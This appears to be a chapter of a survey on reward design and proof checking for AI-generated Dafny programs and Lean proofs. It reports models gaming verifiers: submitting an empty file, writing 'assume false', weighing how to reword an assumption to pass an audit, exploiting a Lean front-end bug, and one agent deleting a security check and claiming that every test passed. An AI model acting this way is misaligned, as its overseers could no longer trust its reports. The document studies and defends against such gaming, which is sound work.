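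A probe inserted as another loop invariant would help to prove itself, because a verifier checking that one pass of the loop preserves the invariants assumes that all of them held before the pass. In a trial on programs with meaningless invariants, most probes passed when the researchers inserted them as invariants, but only about a third as many passed when inserted as separate assertions. The researchers also drop every probe that the verifier can prove without hints. This leaves most DafnyBench tasks with no probes, so the probes mainly affect the harder tasks.

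One published episode shows the ratio at work. The program reports whether a key occurs exactly once in an array, and the scores fit one open postcondition (weight 0.5) and two invariant obligations (weight 1):

| Submission | What the verifier could not prove | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the postcondition and one invariant | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | the postcondition | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
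| 3 | an assertion that the model had added | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | 1 | 3 |

The model first wrote a claim that its counter never exceeds 1, which is false if the key occurs twice. It then replaced this claim with the invariant that the answer is "yes" exactly when the counter is 1. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three submissions the same score.

The third submission also shows a possible gap in the scoring. Dafny checks an assertion and then assumes it for the rest of the method, so the postcondition counted as proved even though the assertion it relied on was not. An `assert false` before the return might earn the same partial credit, but it could not earn the two extra points for a complete proof, because the verifier would still report the failed assertion.

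### Ranking shortcuts below honest failures

Those two points are part of a score that also includes penalties for cheating:

```
s = Ω
    − 1   if the specification was altered
    − 3   if the proof assumes what it should prove
    + 2   if the program verifies and neither penalty applies
```

An integrity audit determines whether the penalties apply. Its specification check extracts the contract from the submission and compares it clause by clause with the original. The submission may reformat or reorder clauses, but it may not weaken, strengthen, drop or add any. The proof check searches for unproved assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs, and directives that exclude code from verification. It ignores any that the task's author included.

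These are the scores for six kinds of attempt, with illustrative values of Ω except in the fourth row:

| Attempt | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Program that does not compile | 0 | 0 |
| Verifies with an altered specification | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| No submission | fixed value | −1.5 |
| Verifies with an assumed obligation | 1 − 3 | −2 |

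The −0.6 comes from an episode in which the model had to restore the proof hints in a program that removes odd numbers from an array. On its third try it submitted an essentially empty file. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, and a reward based on Dafny's verdict would have given the attempt full credit. The audit found that the contract was missing. The model then restored the program, added the right invariant and scored 3.

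The penalty for submitting nothing is there because early attempts mostly score near zero, and without it a model might stop submitting. As a side effect, an altered specification scores higher than no submission, so training would make the alteration more likely if all the other attempts at a task ended without one. This should be rare, since any honest submission scores at least 0, even if it does not compile.

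Another episode involved a contract that no program can meet. Given natural numbers x and y with y − x > 2, a method had to return a natural number z such that x < z² < y. No such z exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`, and the program passed Dafny's verifier. The model scored −3 because it had also left out another part of the specification. On the next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. The environment offered no way to report that the task was impossible, so an honest model could only submit a partial proof.

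The proof check is the weaker half of the audit because it can only find constructs on its list, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using the strictest available proof checking in training rewards, arguing that provers will exploit any loophole that earns reward. Within its limits, the audit seems to have worked. At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed it, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the share fell to nearly zero.

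### The proof specialist and the results

Models are often better at writing a program than at proving it correct. Ma and colleagues therefore train one model only to repair proof annotations, then freeze it while they train another model to generate code. Whenever the second model submits a program, the frozen model removes the proof annotations and writes new ones. The system scores both versions with the same audit and keeps the better score, so a poor set of new annotations can't lower the result.

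The main results are for Qwen3.6-35B, on DafnyBench tasks held out from training:

| Training for code generation | Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Binary reward (1 if verified without cheating, otherwise 0) | 71.0% |
| Full method without the specialist | 88.7% |
| Full method | 93.5% |

The binary run also had a specialist, trained with a binary reward, so the difference of more than 22 points comes from the reward. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks model the behaviour needed to fix real problems in Python projects, the full method raised the rate from 56.3% to 100%, compared with 87.5% without the specialist. These figures are probably a little high, because the held-out sets contain only 124 and 109 tasks and the figures are for whichever checkpoint did best on them.

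Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage over the binary reward to groups in which every attempt fails, since the binary reward gives no training signal for those groups. That cannot be the whole explanation. On annotation repair, the untrained model started from about the same level, 67.4%, yet the models trained with the two rewards reached similar scores, 76.7% and 75.2%.

All these percentages measure validity, and the audit does not test the contract. More than half of DafnyBench's specifications failed Zeng and colleagues' two-way proof, so some of the verified programs may have met a weak contract, as Tan's did. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the verified programs behave like the originals.

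One of Tan's warning signs, shrinking outputs, also appeared in these runs. The average response in DafnyBench code generation fell from about 3,950 to 1,300 tokens. Ma and colleagues say that the model had merely stopped restating the contract and describing its plans, and that verification rates rose over the same period. The rising rates are not much reassurance, because Tan's reward also rose while the outputs shrank. A better test would be to run the verified programs on examples that the contract's author never saw.

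In a further experiment in SWE-Proof, the model had to write a patch for the real project as well as the verified program, and the project's own hidden tests graded the patch. The share of problems fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. However, the training reward included the results of those tests, so the gain cannot be credited to the proofs.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a system cannot, in general, notice from its own training data that a model is exploiting a weak specification. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts. They call a wrong answer a hack if the checker accepts it.

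Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of those that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer. Training raises p. Whether the correct share rises with it depends on q, because its rate of change is

```
(1 − q) · (rate of change of p)  −  p · (rate of change of q)
```

For example, suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted outputs that are hacks grows from 30% to 60%. The share of all outputs that are correct then falls from 42% to 32%, but the reward curve shows only the rise in acceptance.

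The training record cannot show which accepted answers are hacks. It contains the prompts, answers, scores and everything computed from them, none of which depends on correctness, so it would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were right. Under candidate (b), for example, both 7 and 8 score 1 for the list [3, 7, 5]. The hack is 8 if the user wanted the maximum, but 7 if the user wanted the smallest number above the maximum. A monitor that sees only the record cannot distinguish these cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, since an adjustment that reduces only hacks in one case reduces only correct answers in the other.

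Tan's warning signs are consistent with this. Shrinking outputs are suspicious only to someone who expects correct answers to be long, and that expectation comes from outside the record. Tan confirmed the suspicion by reading the English descriptions, which a checker never reads. A critic that reads the request also adds outside information, along with its own errors.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The checker compares only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right pair but is wrong before that, so copying the hint is a hack. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, and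 then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning:

| | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, but copied hints were more common at the start, so training reinforced them more often. The starting share also mattered in the researchers' simpler simulations. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness kept improving. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined from the start.

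In this method, an audit determines whether an accepted answer is really correct, which Ma and colleagues' integrity audit does not attempt. The method uses the audited answers to estimate which change to the model would make hacks (accepted but incorrect answers) more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, then adjusts the training step in the opposite direction. If acceptance still grows as before while hacks become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

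Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler version that skipped the removal step improved more slowly at first but ended slightly better, with 98.4% correct under full audits and 96.1% with a quarter audited. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the correctness labels rather than from how the method applies them.

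The researchers deliberately made hacking more likely by supplying the hint and teaching the model to copy it. The audits were never wrong, which made the hacking easier to correct. Auditing a verified program would require hidden tests, a critic or a person to judge whether the program does what the user requested, and errors in those judgements would weaken the correction.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning amplifies such errors in practice. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some results suggest that training only preserves the hacks a model already knew, while others suggest that it multiplies them. The same paper compared repairs to a faulty checker and found that two that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies 38 points apart. The number of faults fixed in a checker or a set of specifications is therefore a poor measure of how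 much safer it has become to train on.

### Finding broken tasks beforehand

Looking for faults before any model trains on them takes less work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for the scoring program. It generates many answers, compares the program's verdicts with those of a stricter version, and looks for wrong answers that only the original accepts. A search that finds none covers only the answers it generated.

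The tasks can also be faulty, like the one that asked for a square between 4 and 8. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for coding tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. In one example, the description asked for a security measure that resets a user's session, but a corrupted test contradicted the description. A coding agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed.

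SpecGuard uses the same language model in three roles:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function that can be run.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that each test supplies an input to the function and compares the result with the output that the test demands.

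Lean then runs the comparison. Suppose the description asks for the maximum, and a test lists 8 as the correct output for [3, 7, 5]. The function returns 7, and Lean can prove that no program agrees with both the function and the test. Hiding the tests from the first agent prevents it from copying their mistakes. The proof covers only the Lean versions, so a mistranslation can produce a false conflict. A task with several correct answers may also produce one, if the function returns one answer and the test requires another.

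Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, so that they contradicted the descriptions. For comparison, a judge model inspected each task five times and gave the majority verdict. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both systems, the results were:

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Proved it in Lean | 51.1% | none |
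| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Declared a broken task sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Declared a sound task broken | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the conflicts than SpecGuard, but marked the rest as sound. SpecGuard more often returned an inconclusive result. Setting aside the inconclusive tasks as well would catch about 92% of the broken tasks, but would also withhold about 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

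The researchers also read 60 of the formalizations behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts they traced, 69% arose when the third agent connected the two translations, and none arose in Lean's proof checking. SpecGuard reported nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, eight of them with a proof. It declared one task sound and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

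SpecGuard is designed to run before a coding agent starts work, but the same check could screen tasks before training and remove those that can be passed only by cheating. It would not remove the tasks that misled Tan's model, because a weak specification does not contradict the request. For example, a program that correctly computes the maximum satisfies (b).

Finding a weak specification requires a comparison in the other direction, to see whether the given contract accepts results that the description excludes. SpecGuard's first agent might be able to write the specification needed for that comparison. Lean proved the agent's specifications equivalent to human-written ones on 180 of 187 VERINA tasks. A system could apply the implication test from *Re:Form* and flag any task whose contract does not imply the agent's specification. Biyani and Dvijotham did not try this, and VERINA's short,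 self-contained problems are much easier to specify than those in SWE-bench.

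## Accepting the result: what the kernel guarantees and what a person must read

When a model returns a finished proof in Lean, programs can do nearly all the work of deciding whether to accept it. They cannot decide whether the theorem matches what the user wanted, so a person still has to read its statement and the definitions it uses, which can range from one line to thousands.

### Why a clean compile is not enough

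If a Lean file compiles without errors, the kernel has accepted every proof that reached it. The file may still lack the theorem the user asked for, or depend on an assumption hidden in an imported file.

The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from spring 2025, ran into this problem. They had trained the model with Lean's verdict as the reward, and it found a bug that made some unfinished proofs look complete. The user GasStationManager (2025) raised the case on Lean's community forum in *A more robust RL pipeline?*. In the thread, Jason Rute said that the developers had "trusted the Lean front end too much". If the front end drops a theorem, the kernel never receives it and has no error to report. Rute proposed a checker that would also list the axioms behind each theorem and compare its statement with the original.

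GasStationManager instead had language models read the proofs. One of the faulty proofs contained `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma, in place of an argument. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both noticed it, but both also rejected a second proof that the checkers had accepted, because they could not follow its tactics. Newer models would probably do better, but a program can determine whether a proof is valid without reading the argument.

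Lean's reference manual now describes four checks of increasing strength. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem as the file states it | an imported theorem may be unfinished |
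| Print the axioms | reveals gaps and added axioms anywhere the proof depends on | code in the file may have registered a theorem without a proof |
| Replay with lean4checker | sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | the file may have changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Compare with Comparator | builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | the trusted copy may be wrong, or the tools may have bugs |

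The first check is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether their own proof is finished. The manual reserves the last check for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and a model trained to get past a checker is a similar case.

### A trusted copy of the statement

The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, built Comparator to judge proofs by language models in a mathematics competition. The user writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof open. For the maximum task, it could contain:

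```
def IsMax (s : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ∈ s ∧ ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ r

theorem has_max (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) :
    ∃ r, IsMax s r := sorry
```

The definition is candidate (d), and the theorem says that every non-empty list has a maximum. Suppose the model returns a solution file with the same theorem and a proof, but changes the definition of `IsMax` to `True`. The number 0 now satisfies `IsMax` for every list, so the proof takes one step. Comparing only the theorem's text would miss the change, because that text is still identical, character for character.

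According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page (Reservoir is Lean's package index), the program works as follows:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution separately, each in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles.
2. It exports both to a plain format, so that it never has to load the files that the solution's code produced.
3. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they use. The altered `IsMax` fails here.
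4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list that the user has approved.
5. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel, and through a second kernel if the user has switched that on.

If all the steps succeed, the solution proves the statement in the challenge, uses no other axioms, and passes the kernel's check. These guarantees assume that everything the challenge file imports is trustworthy, that the sandbox works, and that at least one of the kernels used is correct. They also assume that the user did not compile the solution beforehand, since its code could have altered the challenge file.

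GasStationManager's SafeVerify is an older and simpler tool for the same purpose. It compares two compiled files, replays them through the kernel and allows the same three axioms. It does not replay the imported files or provide a sandbox, though the user can add one. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page also describes a trap for people who write specifications. Suppose the model has to write a function as well as a proof:

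```
def findMax (s : List Int) : Int := sorry

def Correct (s : List Int) : Prop := IsMax s (findMax s)

theorem ok (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) : Correct s := sorry
```

SafeVerify has to let the model replace the body of `findMax`, so it allows changes to any definition that depends on `sorry`. `Correct` depends on `findMax`, so the model may also redefine `Correct` as `True`. The author can prevent this by stating the theorem directly as `IsMax s (findMax s)`. `IsMax` takes the result as an argument and doesn't depend on `sorry`, so the model must leave it unchanged.

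Comparator instead makes the user list by name each definition that the model may fill in. It checks the type of what the model supplies, but cannot check whether it is a useful answer. A model can, for example, restate the question as its answer. The documentation therefore requires another reviewer, possibly a person, for every challenge with an answer slot.

### Axioms and second kernels

The usual list of permitted axioms has three entries, which Mathlib also relies on:

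| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Quot.sound` | treating related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4 |
| `Classical.choice` | choosing an element from any non-empty collection |

Lean reports an unfinished proof as a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, so the list excludes unfinished proofs as well as invented assumptions. A user can approve more axioms, such as results cited in the papers that Theo formalized, but then has to read each one as carefully as the theorem.

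One disputed case is `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running a compiled program. For example, it can count the primes below 1,000 if a proof needs that number. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler and on any replacement code that a library has supplied for speed. Lean records this dependence as a separate axiom.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate* (2026), audited 635 released proofs of problems from miniF2F, the collection of competition problems. With an axiom list that allowed trust in the compiler, every proof passed. With only the three standard axioms, the results were:

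| Prover | Proofs | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 186 | 11 |

All 11 failures used `native_decide`, but they are not necessarily errors. GasStationManager had found the same number with SafeVerify in 2025 and examined one, in which the tactic only counted the elements of a small set. The audit also covered a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, but its published "proofs" were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of every proof.

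Yang and colleagues also scored how well the formal statements matched the English problems, and rated 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set as misaligned. They used an automatic measure of text similarity, which is a crude way to detect a missing condition or a wrong quantifier. Their rate is close to the 16.4% that Chen and colleagues' experts found in miniF2F, but the two methods may have flagged different statements. Even so, the statements seem to be a much larger source of error than the proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 possible defects in five Lean benchmarks and their variants, of which programs confirmed 398, including false theorems and vacuous ones.

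A kernel is a small program, but it can still have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) report that in July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that could have let a malicious file get a false theorem accepted as proved, even under Comparator. Using a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk because a false proof must then pass both. Lean's presentation slides (2026) list four kernels: the standard one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. A public site runs these and others, and any disagreement between them points to a bug in at least one. Comparator supports nanoda directly. The developers advise users who need this protection to keep nanoda up to date, since it has had bugs too.

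### 29,511 theorems and one line to read

With these checks in place, nobody has to read the proof. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents worked for eleven days and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote, checked and proved the 29,511 theorems that make up the proof.

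The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which stores every theorem statement separately from its proof. An agent could therefore prove one theorem by assuming others that nobody had proved yet, while its teammates worked on those. This is only useful if the assumed statements are true, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it.

The reviews caught several false statements. On the ninth day, agents found and corrected one, and in less than three hours they had proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the eleventh day, a false lemma passed one review, but another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different false lemma. It had concluded that two maps were equal because multiplying them by the same number gave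 equal results. That step can fail. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

As with MerLean-Prover's intermediate statements, missing these errors would have wasted time but not compromised the final theorem. Lean cannot prove a false statement if its logic and kernel are sound, so the false lemma would have remained unproved, as would every theorem that depended on it.

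An intermediate statement can also be true but mean something other than its name suggests. Several definitions in the Fermat proof are narrower than the ones in textbooks. To see why this is harmless, consider the proof in outline. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem would give rise to a certain equation, called a Frey curve. The proof shows that this curve would have to be "modular", and also that it could not be. If P stands for whatever the agents' definition of "modular" really says, the two halves are:

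```
counterexample  ⇒  its Frey curve has property P
counterexample  ⇒  its Frey curve does not have property P
```

Then no counterexample can exist, whatever P means. Both halves must use the same definition, which the kernel checks, but that definition does not have to match the textbook. The final theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so an unusual definition of "modular" cannot change its meaning.

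The same definition matters to anyone who wants to reuse one of the intermediate theorems. The project's documentation warns against citing any of its versions of famous results as the general theorem. For a reader interested in modular curves, the meaning of P is part of the statement.

When the last proof was finished, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as "proved", but the whole proof had not yet been completely checked. Prove2Me compiles each proof against only the statements it uses. If one agent had proved theorem A from theorem B, and another had proved B from A, both proofs would compile although neither theorem had been established. A Claude agent told the project's readers to wait for an independent check, which would also confirm that the dependencies were not circular.

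The team then went through these steps:

1. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. They built everything as a single Lean project, which would have failed if the final theorem had used a gap or a fourth axiom.
3. They ran Comparator with a challenge file that imported only Mathlib.
4. They ran nanoda, with small changes for speed, and it accepted every theorem and definition.

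The combined build also derived Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version, so a reader does not have to rely on a statement written for this proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, said in Anthropic's announcement that the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

No one is likely to read those 13 million lines. The published files lack the agents' comments, many helper lemmas have machine-generated names, and a full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, but none of this weakens the theorem.

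### One wrong line

An error in the goal itself would have been a different matter. Here is the correct statement next to one with a small mistake:

| | Statement, for all positive integers a, b and c |
|---|---|
| Correct | for every n above 2, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ |
| Wrong | for some n above 2, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ |

The second version says only that no three numbers satisfy the equation for every exponent at once. It has a short proof. If the numbers satisfied the equation for n = 3, then c would be larger than both a and b, because all three are positive. It would follow that

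```
c⁴ = c·c³ = c·a³ + c·b³ > a⁴ + b⁴
```

so the equation would fail for n = 4. The statement is true, the proof uses at most the standard axioms, and every kernel would accept it. If the challenge file contained the same mistake, Comparator would accept it too. The agents would have finished within minutes instead of eleven days, and that might have been the only warning.

As with programs, a statement that claims too much is easier to notice. If this one had allowed zero as well as positive integers, it would have been false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the agents could not have proved it.

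The same applies to every definition the final statement uses. Mathlib's definition of a power is unlikely to be wrong, because thousands of other theorems depend on it. A new definition written for one project hasn't been tested in this way, so a person has to read it along with the theorem.

### Why programs need more reading

A program's specification usually has many statements like Fermat's one line. The contract for the maximum task has a precondition and two postconditions, and a user depends on all three. Dropping either postcondition produces candidate (b) or (c), and the omission won't cause any later step of the proof to fail.

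Parts of a verified program work like intermediate lemmas. If a loop invariant is too weak, the postcondition fails to verify. Similarly, if a method is called only by other methods and its contract is too weak, those callers often fail to verify because they need a property that the contract doesn't guarantee. A person therefore needs to read the contracts of the methods that users call directly, and can leave most of the internal ones to the verifier. This works only if the outer contracts are complete. If they don't specify the result, a weak internal contract will not cause a failure.

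Serbanuta and colleagues' work on VeriContest shows how much lies outside the kernel's guarantee even when the acceptance rules are strict. Their system starts from a Rust program with a Verus specification and takes four steps:

1. It restates the specification in a form that their tools can process. A program did this for 768 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 for the other 239.
2. It translates the Rust code and the specification into Lean.
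3. It turns each specification into one or more theorems.
4. Agents prove the theorems.

One problem is to reverse the digits of an integer, and to return 0 if the reversed number does not fit in 32 bits. The restated specification defines the reversed number with a short recursive function and requires the program's output to equal it. In the Lean version, a violated postcondition makes the program return an error, so the theorem is only that the program returns a result for every input in range. A reader cannot learn from the theorem alone what the program is supposed to do, because the requirement is in the definitions it uses.

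In the fourth step, an agent could fill in only the proof. The theorem and all the generated code around it had to remain byte-for-byte identical to what the system produced, so an agent could not redefine a function that the theorem used. Only the three standard axioms were allowed, which also excluded `native_decide`. Serbanuta and colleagues then checked every accepted proof again in a fresh copy of the project. An agent could return a theorem it judged to be false, with a reason, so it did not have to either cheat or keep trying to prove it.

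These rules protect the theorem from the agents, but the theorem is about a Lean translation of the Rust program that people run. If the translation changed the program's behaviour, the proof would still be valid but might not hold for the Rust version. The researchers ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and the output matched that of the Rust versions every time. For 27 problems, they had to change the code or a helper definition before the tools could translate it, for example by representing text as a list of bytes. They used separate tests or arguments to check that each change preserved the meaning.

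Lean has the compensating advantage that anyone can recheck its proofs, with a different kernel if they like, whereas nobody can check a Verus verdict outside Verus.

A library of formal mathematics requires even more reading, because people will use all of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe Meta's attempt in spring 2026 to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The result had about 45,000 definitions and theorems that compiled, and other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community soon objected, and one of them examined a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find one without a fatal error. That is one person's assessment of one book, but compilation cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

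| Project | What Lean checked | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 29,511 theorems | one line |
| VeriContest in Lean | 1,325 theorems | 1,007 specifications and their helper definitions |
| Meta's textbooks | about 45,000 definitions and theorems | nearly all of their statements |

The second row also requires trust in the translation from Rust. In the third row, a critic model can reduce the work by pointing out suspicious statements, but it makes errors at the rates described in the section on judging meaning.

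### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper for human readers and a Lean version that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

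People use the word "autoformalization" for two different tasks. In the first, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the model has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, using a written proof as a guide. In the second, the model has to translate a whole text, including every definition and each step of the argument. A system built for the first task doesn't need to follow the written proof, and should depart from it if it is wrong.

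A small example makes this clear. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra this theorem with a faulty proof, which factors the polynomial incorrectly:

| | Factorization | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proof | (x − 1)(x + 1)² | −1 |
| Correct | (x − 1)²(x + 1) | 1 |

The user asked the model to write "this argument" in Lean. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. That proof establishes the theorem, but the user's argument is still wrong. A user who saw only that the file compiled might conclude that the original argument was correct.

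One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper concerns the solution of a simpler equation with a given function F on one side. It bounds the first m derivatives of the solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest statement in the Lean files requires the first m + 5, so its bound is weaker. Both proofs sum the same kind of infinite series, but the Lean proof estimates the terms in a way that requires one more derivative.

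The second difference comes later and is larger. The paper bounds the effect of pressure with a formula that depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity, while the Lean version's formula also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other. For one step, the paper relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not need because it takes a different route.

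Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean files do not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct, and that the paper needs the same review as any other. They do not claim that the paper contains an error, and they acknowledge that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Both mismatches are in intermediate steps, as are the restricted definitions in the Fermat proof. Lean has checked that the bounds it was given imply the final theorem, so the theorem is correct if it is stated correctly, even if every lemma in the paper differs from its Lean counterpart.

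The dispute is therefore about what Lean has checked, and whether that is enough depends on what a reader wants to use. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof after reading the statement. The proof does not justify citing the bound with m + 4 derivatives in a new paper, because Lean has checked only a weaker bound. Most mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a valid Lean proof doesn't help them do that if the written explanation of the method is wrong.

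The researchers point out that translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle the matter. Someone would have to check that translation too, and then compare its reasoning with the paper's.

The same result also raises a question about its final statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution of its Navier–Stokes problem. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seems to qualify only through a "controversial loophole". People who know the problem must judge whether the theorem answers the question that the institute meant to ask, and comparing lemmas would not help them.

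### Does a hardness theorem rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a sentence that makes sense only if a certain number exists.

Take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in the variables n and x₁ to xₖ. Let n₀ be the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ, and let r = 1/(n₀ + 1). A textbook then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence is about a number r that may not exist. These two polynomials show both possibilities:

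| Polynomial | Values of n for which p = 0 has a solution | n₀ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + n − 3 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1/5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − n | all of them, for example with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 | does not exist | does not exist |

The researchers argue that in the second case, a faithful translator should report that the sentence cannot be translated. But a model could use Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. n₀ would then be 0 and r would be 1 in Lean, which would accept a one-step proof about a number that the textbook never defined. A loop that revises the translation until Lean accepts it could stop at this version.

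To be right in every case, a translator would have to decide whether n₀ exists. This is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general. Someone with a device that solved the halting problem could check whether a given n qualifies by asking whether a search for a solution of p = 0 ever ends. Testing each n in turn, they would eventually find one that qualifies if it exists, but otherwise they would keep testing forever without learning that none does. The researchers show that no cleverer use of the device works for all polynomials with nine or more x-variables.

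They then complicate the definition of the number by adding alternations of "for every" and "there is", each of which makes the problem harder. They measure the difficulty with an index, the number of nested limits a computation needs. The halting problem has index 1. A program can run the given program for more and more steps, answering "no" until the given program stops and "yes" from then on. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can tell in general whether a "no" is final. The existence of n₀ has index 2, and the more complicated versions have index 3, 4 and so on. A translator that handled all of them would have to solve a problem with infinite index, which is what the researchers mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

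The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none exists. It does not apply to one that may also answer "I don't know". Such a translator could define n₀ so that Lean rejects the file until someone proves that the number exists. The proof is easy for the first polynomial, where 4 qualifies because x₁ + x₂ cannot equal −1. No proof exists for the second, so the file would never compile. The translator would leave some meaningful sentences untranslated, but it would not turn a meaningless one into a theorem in this way.

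The theorem also doesn't establish how often translators go wrong on the texts that people give them. Similarly, no program can decide for every loop whether it ends (the halting problem), but Dafny proves termination without help for many ordinary loops, including the one in the maximum task. The faults that reviewers have found in formal statements are mostly missing conditions and misread operators, which have nothing to do with undecidable polynomials. A translator could avoid nearly all of these faults or make them constantly without contradicting the theorem, so only measurements on real texts can show how often they occur.

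In practice, models do make the mistake shown in the empty-set example. The false theorem about sets of matrices arose in the same way. Subtraction of natural numbers and division by zero, which Lean defines as 0, carry the same risk. Anyone who reads a challenge file should therefore check, for each of these operations, whether the statement excludes the inputs for which the operation lacks its usual meaning.
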